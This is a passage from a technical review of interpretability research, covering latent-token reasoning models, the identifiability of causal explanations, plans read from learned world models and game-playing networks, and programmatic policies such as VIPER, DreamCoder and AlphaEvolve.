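Aswal and colleagues also object to sorting latent tokens into used and unused. When they patched the GPT-2 models on logic puzzles, restoring the latent tokens brought back none of the clean answer, while restoring the question brought back most of it. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent tokens together had a strong effect in Coconut and CODI, even with the rest of the input corrupted. With Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was still strong in CODI but almost disappeared in Coconut.

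They then looked for influence too small for patching to detect. For each latent token, they found the few directions in which a small change would affect the model's error most, and multiplied the part of the state along those directions by a factor α. If the state is (3, 4) and the sensitive direction is the first coordinate, α = 0 gives (0, 4) and α = 10 gives (30, 4). As a control, they did the same with random directions.

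Setting α to 0 lowered accuracy on arithmetic in every model, while removing random directions had no effect. Setting α to 0 made no difference on logic puzzles, but large values changed Coconut's answers far more often than the same increase in random directions. Aswal and colleagues take this to mean that the tokens still have some influence even when the model doesn't need them. The arithmetic result is convincing, but the logic puzzle result is weaker. A state multiplied by 50 or 100 is unlike anything the model normally produces, so the result shows only that the model could respond to these directions.

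*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, describing latent vectors as faithful, steerable encodings of reasoning steps. Turning an early latent vector slightly towards a direction that supported the correct answer, without changing its length, changed the model's answer in 21.5 per cent of cases. A single step along the gradient, the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer, changed the answer in 24.1 per cent of cases. Removing all the latent vectors changed it in only 10.7 per cent.

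A small edit can have a larger effect than removal because it adds information. The researchers used the correct answer to choose both edits, so the results show that the model reads from these vectors, but not that the vectors already held a reasoning step. Transplanting a whole latent sequence from another problem is a better test of what the vectors contain. This changed 2.5 per cent of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95 per cent. Chang and colleagues give more importance to the direction of the change, which they report was towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases. Chance would give about 50 per cent if both directions were equally likely.

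Edits based on their analysis also improved accuracy without retraining, which is stronger evidence in their favour. Their results are compatible with those of Aswal and colleagues if latent vectors can influence an answer without containing a plan that works in another problem.

### Does Coconut search in parallel?

The early-stopping results count against the claim that Coconut solves logic puzzles by following many branches at once in its latent tokens. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this claim more directly in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, and their results depend on whether the model had learned ordinary language first.

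They first fine-tuned four pre-trained models with Coconut's method, ranging from GPT-2 to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Removing the latent tokens lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most 1.0 point. They also tracked the probability of four groups of categories during the reasoning: the correct next one, wrong neighbours that lead elsewhere, the final answer, and all others. With written reasoning, the correct next category had the highest probability until the last step, when the final answer did. With latent tokens, the final answer had the highest probability from the start. The researchers conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from one latent token to the next.

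Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Their latent tokens gave the highest probability to the correct next category but also gave a good deal to the wrong neighbours, as expected if the models kept several branches open. The models also needed these tokens. Without them, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent in a two-layer model and from 91.2 to 34.1 per cent in a 12-layer model. In three further runs of the two-layer design, it fell from 96.0 to 30.9 per cent on average.

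The drop may overstate how much the model uses the tokens to search. During training, these models learned to name the category one step away after one latent token, two steps away after two, and so on. Without latent tokens, a model may name a category from too early on the path. Removing whole tokens also doesn't show whether the wrong neighbours in them affect the answer. To test that, researchers would have to remove one branch from a latent token and check whether the model could still follow it.

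Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think pre-training partly explains the difference, because it teaches a model to settle on one word. They fed the language model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several randomly chosen words. Its predictions became much less spread out in the last layers, and this tendency grew gradually during pre-training. When the same architecture had random weights, its predictions stayed spread out.

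But pre-training can't be the whole explanation. Models that first learned to write out solutions to the puzzles and then learned latent reasoning still kept several branches open. The models trained from scratch also worked on simpler puzzles and had a vocabulary of only 40 tokens and a different training schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

The length of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. With about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 per cent, and a 12-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 per cent. The deeper model scored only 2.4 points lower without its latent tokens. This fits the theory of reasoning by superposition, in which one vector has to hold a separate direction for every reachable category.

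Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found no parallel search in a larger model, QwQ-32B, either. They used Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds the model a probability-weighted average of word embeddings in place of a single word. These averages were usually close to one word, with about as much uncertainty as a choice between two words with probabilities of 96 and 4 per cent. Replacing an average with its most likely word hardly changed the model's hidden states.

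### Latent steps and steps of a calculation

Even when a model needs its latent tokens, it may not use them to work through every step. Liang and Pan lengthened their running calculation to as many as 31 steps. With two or three steps, CODI formed all the intermediate results. From four steps on, they could reliably decode only the last one or two results, and giving the model up to 20 latent tokens did not reliably increase that number.

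This shortcut is possible because the answer often depends on little more than the last few steps. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns a running total of 3 into 31. It turns 8 into 81, which also leaves 31 after division by 50, so whether the total was 3 or 8 no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 numbers that can appear in the question, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses information in this way.

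When a prime number such as 41 replaced 50, no step erased information. CODI's accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same difference in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many steps erased information. A readable result near the end of the latent phase is therefore weak evidence that the model carried out the whole calculation.

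Looped models have a related problem. A natural way to test a pass through the loop is to skip it and see whether the answer changes. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that skipping a pass can't change the answer once the state has settled. In the earlier example where the state approaches 8, one more pass at 8 gives 8 again. Skipping that pass doesn't show whether the passes that brought the state to 8 mattered.

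Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped models, 50 of which solved enough longer inputs to be tested by skipping one pass. Skipping a pass never turned a correct answer into a wrong one in any of the 50. Yet across all 64 models, success on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring when each part of the output stops changing, and how that moment shifts as the input gets longer. If it stays the same, the model has found a shortcut, whereas if it grows in proportion to the length, the model works through the input in order.

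The models had to compute the running result of a series of rearrangements, and they solved the positions in order. Models trained with one pass per item solved one position per pass, and those trained with half as many passes solved two per pass. When the researchers replaced the state at one position and pass, errors spread to later positions at a matching speed. This causally supports the timing measure, at least for small models on tasks with a known correct result at every position.

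### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can fit the results of a successful intervention. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge this for their own experiments and cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning whether the evidence fits only one explanation.

The problem is easiest to see in causal abstraction, a formal way of matching a network to an algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm and maps each of its variables to part of the network's state. She then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. If they agree across many changes, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does.

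Suppose a network is asked for the final size of a team that starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, after which each member recruits 2 people. A hidden state holds only the numbers 3, 5 and 2, and later layers compute the answer, 24, in a single step. A researcher proposes that the network instead calculates 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Her mapping calculates (3 + 5) × 2 from the state and labels the result "new recruits". To raise the new recruits from 16 to 24, the mapping changes the stored 2 to a 3. Her algorithm predicts 8 + 24 = 32, and the network outputs 32. The test succeeds even though the state never held a 16, because the mapping did the multiplication.

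A second researcher proposes that the network computes 3 + 5 = 8, 2 + 1 = 3 and 8 × 3 = 24. He makes the same edit, changing the stored 2 to a 3, which raises his multiplier from 3 to 4. His algorithm predicts 8 × 4 = 32, and the network again answers 32, so the same edit confirms two different algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) makes this objection more generally, arguing that many algorithms can match the same network if the mappings are flexible enough.

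One reply is to restrict the mappings, for instance to weighted sums of the numbers in the state. This rules out the first researcher's mapping, because no fixed weights turn 3, 5 and 2 into (3 + 5) × 2 for every version of the problem. It still allows the second researcher's mapping, because 2 + 1 needs no multiplication. But a restriction can also reject a correct explanation if the network stores a value in a more complicated form.

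Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. This would expose a mapping that has memorised the examples used to build it, but not the first researcher's mapping, which contains the right formula and works for any numbers. Control networks help more here. If the same kind of mapping also fits a network that can't do the task, the mapping itself is probably computing the answer.

New inputs are most useful when the competing explanations predict different answers. In CODI, the fifth latent vector for the team problem showed the 16. A researcher could replace it with the fifth vector from a problem in which a team of 1 gains 3 members and each member then recruits 4 people, which also gives 16 new recruits. The answer to the original problem should stay at 8 + 16 = 24 if the vector stands for the number of new recruits, but change to 8 + 8 × 4 = 40 if it stands for how many people each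 member recruits.

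## Can plans be read from a learned world model?

An agent that plans with a learned world model is easier to trace than a language model with latent tokens, because an engineer can list the agent's predictions and see which one scored highest. Finding out what those predictions are about is harder than listing them.

### Choosing by prediction

Such an agent usually has four learned parts. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a hidden state. A transition model takes that state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state. A reward predictor estimates the immediate payoff of the action, and a value predictor estimates the total payoff the agent can still expect after it. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, describe much the same structure, with an extra output that predicts whether the task will continue. In the simplest case, the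 agent scores each action as

score = r + γ·v

where r is the predicted reward, v is the predicted value of the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later payoffs count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and γ is 0.9. It predicts that a left turn will bring no immediate reward and lead to a state worth 5, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. It predicts that a right turn will bring a reward of 1 and lead to a state worth 3, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so it turns left.

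These numbers explain the choice exactly. If the value after a left turn had been below about 4.1, the robot would have turned right, and an engineer can confirm this by changing the number. But the engineer can't tell from the numbers what in the environment makes left better. The 5 might reflect a shorter corridor, a free lift, or a pattern in the floor tiles that often came before successful deliveries during training.

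Looking further ahead adds more terms to each action's score. If a second step after the right turn gave a reward of 2 and led to a state worth 3, the right turn would score 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23, more than the left turn's 4.5. An explanation therefore also has to include how far ahead the agent looked and along which paths.

MuZero, a DeepMind system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explores possible futures as a branching tree. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. A policy network first suggests how promising each action is, and each simulation then follows the actions with the highest priority:

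priority = Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the value found for the action so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, N is the number of simulations that passed through this state, n is the number that tried this action, and c is about 1.25. After 16 simulations, an untried action with P = 0.3 gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.5, while one with P = 0.01 gets 0.05. The more often the search tries an action, the more likely MuZero is to take it. MuZero may therefore reject an action because the search hardly examined it, not because it predicted a bad outcome.

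### Three training targets

The contents of a hidden state depend partly on what the model had to predict in training. Agents in the Dreamer family learn to reconstruct their observations and rewards, then improve their behaviour in imagined sequences of states. Their hidden states must keep enough detail to reconstruct the scene, including details that don't matter for the task.

MuZero learns to predict only rewards, values and policies. During training, it starts from a real observation, applies five real actions to its hidden state, and compares its predictions at each step with the rewards that followed and the values and policies its search produced. Training does not require the hidden state to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that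 make its planning most accurate.

Researchers call the ideal result a value-equivalent model, because planning in it yields the same rewards as planning in the real environment. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer by a ramp or by a lift, and both routes take the same time and earn the same reward. A value-equivalent model could give the two situations the same hidden state. No probe could then distinguish the ramp from the lift, but the robot would still plan perfectly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model that produces accurate images can still be poor for control if it misses something that affects the reward.

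Models in the JEPA family (short for "joint-embedding predictive architecture") predict the encoder's own output for the next observation. With E for the encoder, T for the transition model and a for the action, training reduces

error = |T(E(now), a) − E(next)|²

The formula has a trivial solution in which the encoder turns every image into (0, 0) and the transition model always predicts (0, 0). The error is then zero, but the model is useless. Developers therefore add a term that keeps the representations varied. Training such a model requires neither rewards nor reconstructing images, so it might serve many tasks, but its coordinates may not correspond to quantities that people have names for.

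### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn a model of each game. This might suggest that MuZero had learned the rules in some hidden form. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout to test how accurate their learned models were. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually brought.

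Judged by its own standard, MuZero's model made accurate predictions for the first few steps, but they then got steadily worse, even for the agent's usual behaviour. The predictions were also worse for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, a model from early in training made inaccurate predictions about the better strategies that the same agent learned later.

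He and colleagues then let the agents plan without the policy network's suggestions, giving every action the same prior probability. They also removed the value network's estimates, so that the results depended on the transition and reward predictions. Planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Besides saving time, the policy network therefore keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict. He and colleagues speculate that the learned model helps mainly by giving MuZero a better internal representation of values and policies.

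The original experiments were more favourable for Go, where MuZero's learned model supported search as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator did, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. If the policy network alone would have made the same move, the search tree may have had no influence on it, so an engineer should check this before using the tree to explain an Atari move.

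### Pictures of imagined futures

Researchers can inspect a hidden state by training a decoder to turn it back into an image. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained decoders alongside MuZero for 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. They decoded the states the encoder produced from real observations and those the transition model predicted several steps ahead.

In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for the first few steps and blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoded present. MuZero presumably still had some information about where the ball was, because it scored about 359 points, compared with 383 for an agent trained without a decoder. The ball covers so few pixels that a decoder can leave it out with almost no effect on its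 training score.

The original MuZero's hidden states may also be harder to decode than these pictures suggest. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system, which encouraged the hidden states to hold information that a decoder can turn into a picture. For Atari, they gave the decoder's errors 25 times the weight they used for board games and added a loss term that pulled predicted states towards encoded ones. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports that without such a term, the predicted states usually drift away from the states that the encoder produces for the real observations. A probe or decoder fitted only to encoded states could therefore misread predicted ones.

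Even a perfect picture of what the agent predicts would not show why it acts. Suppose the robot turns left, and its decoded predictions show a person in the right corridor and nobody in the left one. The robot may have turned left to avoid the person, or its value predictor may respond only to the floor tiles, which also differ between the corridors. A researcher could test this by removing the person from the imagined state, leaving the tiles unchanged, and checking whether the predicted value changes.

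### Plans in chess and Sokoban

Researchers have had more success with networks that play board games, starting with the concepts those networks use. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found concepts a linear probe can read, including a 2022 study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. Four top grandmasters studied the extracted concepts and got better at solving positions that illustrated them. This is good evidence that people can learn from what the network has stored. It is only weak evidence about which concept led AlphaZero to a particular move, and a concept such as "weak king" is not in itself a plan.

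*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for plans in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but the researchers studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so they could test whether the state for a future move's square held information about that move.

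In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its state for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing has moved to h4 yet. To test this, they patched in states from a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. At the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most influential square with no obvious role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

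They also found a route for this information through one attention head, a component that copies information between squares. The head often linked the destination of the third move to that of the first. Deleting that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads linked squares according to how a knight, bishop or rook moves, and seemed to compute what the piece could do after the third move. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

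The researchers chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the full collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. A network that can look ahead may still not act on the result, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

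Bush and colleagues went further and made an agent carry out a different plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three layers that each keep a hidden state for every square, and it updates these states three times before each move. It has no separate transition model.

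The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never". They did far better on the hidden states than on the board itself. Drawn as arrows over the whole grid, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target at the same time, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent used the time to plan.

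To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

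| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so some of the effect may come from making the short route's squares look strange to the agent. The researchers also renewed the "never" signal at every step, which is a stronger intervention than editing a plan once. But the probe directions were much more reliable, and in the examples shown, the decoded arrows also switched to the long route. This is among the best causal evidence that someone has read a plan from a network's hidden states.

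However, none of these networks plans with a learned transition model. AlphaZero and the full Leela program search with the real rules of chess, and the Sokoban agent has no explicit world model. The experiments show that a network can hold a readable plan in its hidden states, but they don't test whether the imagined states of a system like MuZero are equally readable.

### Good predictions from an incoherent model

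Even when a model predicts well, it may not have learned the rules that a person would use to explain its predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.)

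Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the model used something like this law, it should need little extra training to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It found a different meaningless formula for each of four other samples. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

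They found a similar problem in models trained on the moves of the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, some models got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board often matched those on the real one. The models had retained little information beyond what was needed to predict the next move, much as a value-equivalent model can omit the difference between a ramp and a lift.

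The researchers also tested whether an Othello model treats different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board. They trained each model on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a Transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one with no previous training scored 0.708. Other designs benefited from their Othello training, but none scored above 0.682.

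This test measures how a model adapts to a new task, not what it computes during the old one. A model might track the true state while predicting orbits and still fail to use it during further training. Vafa and colleagues chose to study adaptation because a probe can't show which information a model relies on. Their models predict sequences and don't choose actions, so the results are a warning for planning agents but not a direct test of them. Even if a robot's world model predicted its path to the centimetre, an engineer would not know from this whether the model would cope with a heavier load.

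### Robots, video and simulated bodies

The board-game studies had several advantages that a robot doesn't offer. The networks kept a separate state for each square, there were few possible moves, and the researchers could learn the correct plan by computing the best line of play or watching the agent finish the level.

Some of the methods carry over to video games. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied linear probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The probes could read the positions of objects and the score, and shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the simulators' predictions accordingly. The simulators therefore seem to use this information to predict the game. These results don't explain why a player that relied on the simulators would choose one action over another.

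*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested agents from all three approaches on simple simulated machines. DreamerV3 reconstructs observations, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and values somewhat as MuZero does, and LeWorldModel belongs to the JEPA family. The researchers had each model predict the hidden state that would follow a series of actions, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and encoded the actual result. If the model has learned how its world works, the two hidden states should match.

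The imagined states often didn't match the real ones, even when the agent did well. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, a version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true starting velocities scored 865, nearly as much as the 878 of a version given the full physical state. Yet after 30 imagined steps, less than a second of simulated time, its hidden states matched the real ones with an R² of only 5 per cent. LeWorldModel, working from images, matched the real states at 96.7 per cent after ten steps but scored only 151, because it couldn't predict well enough far enough ahead to cover the whole swing.

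Probes gave little warning of this. They could usually read positions from the hidden states with 0 to 7 per cent of the error of a control with shuffled labels. Errors for velocities were higher, at 3 to 22 per cent, and models that worked from images did worst. In a separate simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner perfect information about the present and added noise only to its predictions. The agent's performance fell, but the probes still scored perfectly. An overseer who checks only whether the present state is readable can therefore miss errors in every prediction the agent makes.

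A world model's errors about what each action would change are the most relevant ones for explaining a choice. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested for such errors using Cheetah, a simulated running robot. She started from the same state several times, applied different forces to the joints, and compared the real effect on the robot's speed after five steps with the effect the model predicted. Before judging the predictions, she checked that a probe could read the current speed from the model's hidden state and detect the real effects of the forces.

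Three LeWorldModel networks passed both checks, but their predictions of the forces' effects were worse than predicting no effect. The predicted change in the hidden state was roughly right overall, with a similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, but the part related to speed pointed in the wrong direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. As a simplified example, suppose the real action changes the hidden state by (10, 1), the model predicts (10, −2), and the second number stands for speed. The two changes have a similarity of about 0.96, but the model predicts that the robot will slow down when it will speed up.

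Five networks of another design, PreJEPA, did not fail this severely on the same task, although their imagined effects were still less accurate than what the probe could read from the real outcomes. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, one of three LeWorldModel networks failed severely. Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the running task. All five had similarly small errors in predicting rewards, but the largest predicted the robot's movements worst and its performance collapsed. Accurate reward predictions therefore don't guarantee that an agent correctly predicts what its possible actions would do.

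Research on video models suggests the same. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite work by Motamed and colleagues, who found that models producing realistic video still violate basic physical principles. They also cite Joseph and colleagues (2026), who used probes and targeted deletions to study how two video models represent physics. Those two models process video without taking actions, and the study did not test their predictions of the future.

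Vakalis's method would be hard to use on a real vehicle, because it depends on returning to exactly the same state and trying a different action. Chess, Sokoban and simulators allow this. But once a real car has braked at a junction, engineers cannot go back and find out what would have happened if it had kept going, so they would have to rely on a simulator whose predictions might be wrong.

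## Are decisions made by compact programs easier to follow?

If engineers logged a car's inputs, they can rerun the controller that made it brake, whether that controller is a neural network or a program. With a program, they can also read the steps between the inputs and the action, because each step uses quantities with a defined meaning.

### One logged decision

Suppose these four lines control a warehouse vehicle:

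```
if battery < 20 and charger_free: go to charger
else if carrying_load: go to drop-off point
else if orders > 0: go to shelf
else: wait
```

The log entry for 14:02 shows a battery level of 18, an occupied charger, no load and three orders. The first condition fails because the charger is occupied, and the second fails because the vehicle is empty. The third holds, so the vehicle goes to a shelf. To check what caused this, an engineer changes the entry so that the charger is free and reruns the program. The vehicle now goes to the charger, so the occupied charger was a cause. Changing the number of orders from three to five does not change where the vehicle goes.

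This intervention is like those on latent tokens, but the result is easier to interpret. When Liang and Pan patched one latent token and nothing changed, other copies of the information may have outweighed the patch. In the program, each quantity has one value, and the engineer can see every line that uses it.

The engineer can also find faults that haven't caused trouble yet. For example, if the battery is at 3 and the charger is occupied, the program keeps sending the vehicle to shelves until it stops in an aisle. However, rerunning the program shows only what the vehicle would have decided, not what would have happened in the warehouse afterwards.

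### Three ways to find a program

An engineer can write a four-line program by hand. For harder tasks, researchers developed several ways to find programs automatically. Three from 2018 to 2020 were especially influential.

One way is to copy a neural network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which distils a trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A tree trained only on the network's own games would not learn how to recover from mistakes the network never makes. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. It picks training examples in proportion to

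weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the payoff the network expects from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the payoff it expects after the worst possible action. If the actions in one state are worth 10 and 9.8, the weight is 0.2. If they are worth 10 and 0, the weight is 10, so VIPER picks that state 50 times as often. The training thus concentrates on states where a mistake is costly. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score. An earlier method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes.

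Trees are also easy to check by computer. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in their tests. But a solver, which searches for inputs that violate a stated rule, found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball starting near the edge. The researchers added a node to fix this, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose the simplified game.

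A second way is to search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in a small programming language. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) did this for a simulated racing car. The search covered only programs that fit a template, and it looked for ones whose actions were close to those of a neural network that drove the car. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program that drove much more slowly on one track, and found none for the other within twelve hours.

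The program they found for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors:

acceleration = 3.97·(target − rpm) + 0.01·(sum of the last five errors) + 48.79·(previous rpm − rpm)

Here rpm is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and each error is the target minus the engine speed. The target is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track (0.44 within 0.001 of the centre, and 0.40 otherwise). At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the result is about 0.08 in the centre (3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.1) and −0.08 elsewhere.

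A third way is to build up a library of reusable routines. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that starts with basic operations and a set of tasks. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, looks for fragments that recur in the solutions it finds, and adds a fragment to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, a fragment of 10 symbols that appears in six solutions takes up 60 symbols. Storing it once in the library and calling it with one symbol in each solution reduces the total to 16. A neural network then learns to guide the next round of search.

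DreamCoder first learned a routine that filters a list, then used it to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the list. The sorting program needs five calls to library routines, but 32 calls when written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues describe the 32-call version as "long and cryptic".

### Programs written by language models

More recent systems use language models to write the candidate programs. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model modifies some of the better ones and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the results. AlphaEvolve's programs can stay in use for a long time, unlike those that some language models write to answer a single question. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that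 one of them had been scheduling work in Google's data centres for over a year and had recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind listed interpretability and ease of debugging among the advantages of human-readable code.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

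Many users judge AlphaEvolve's programs without reading them closely. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The programs could be over 1,000 lines long, and the mathematicians mostly relied on charts of the scores, the mathematical objects the programs constructed, and pictures of those objects. This is reasonable when people can check the result separately. For example, they can check whether the spheres in an arrangement overlap without knowing how the code found it. But a good score is not enough for a vehicle controller, because it will face situations that nobody has tested.

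### Why short programs can be hard to understand

Even a program of a few lines can be hard for experts to understand. The creators of FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, wrote that its programs "tend to be interpretable". *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) tested this claim on programs that place items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, without knowing which items will come next.

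One of these programs ranks the bins with a list of conditions on how much space would remain. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the open bins have 60 and 90 units left. The first bin would have 10 units left, which gives it a priority of 0.95. The second would have 40, which gives it 0.99, so the program chooses the looser fit. Anyone can trace this choice, but the reason for it isn't in the code. Herrmann and Pallez suggest that it works because every item has a size of at least 20, so no item could fill a gap of 10. They also found ten lines of code that have no effect in practice.

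Another FunSearch program is shorter but harder to understand. One line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could interpret only this line from the code, and they needed several sets of experiments to work out what the program did. They then designed a rule with two adjustable numbers that they report is simpler, more efficient and useful for a wider range of problems, so good performance did not require the obscure code.

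Learned routines can be hard to understand because they lack meaningful names. DreamCoder's search rewards short code, and short code doesn't need names that people would recognise. Suppose a similar system compresses the warehouse vehicle's choice of order into a single call, g3(orders), with this library behind it:

```
g3(L) = g2(g1, L)
g2(f, L) = go through L, keeping whichever item f returns
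g1(a, b) = a if a.wait - 2*a.distance > b.wait - 2*b.distance, else b
```

In the expanded program, the vehicle picks the order with the highest waiting time minus twice the distance. An order that has waited 10 minutes and is 4 aisles away scores 2. One that has waited 6 minutes and is 1 aisle away scores 4, so the vehicle fetches the newer order first. With 30 orders, the single call expands to 29 comparisons, each with two multiplications and two subtractions, or 145 operations in all. Reuse adds another difficulty. If the routine that schedules repairs also calls g1, an engineer who changes the 2 to a 3 for deliveries will also change the repair schedule.

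*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, cites research in which models became less interpretable as people had to do more operations in their heads. It also cites a finding that people readily understand a model that uses no more than seven pieces of information.

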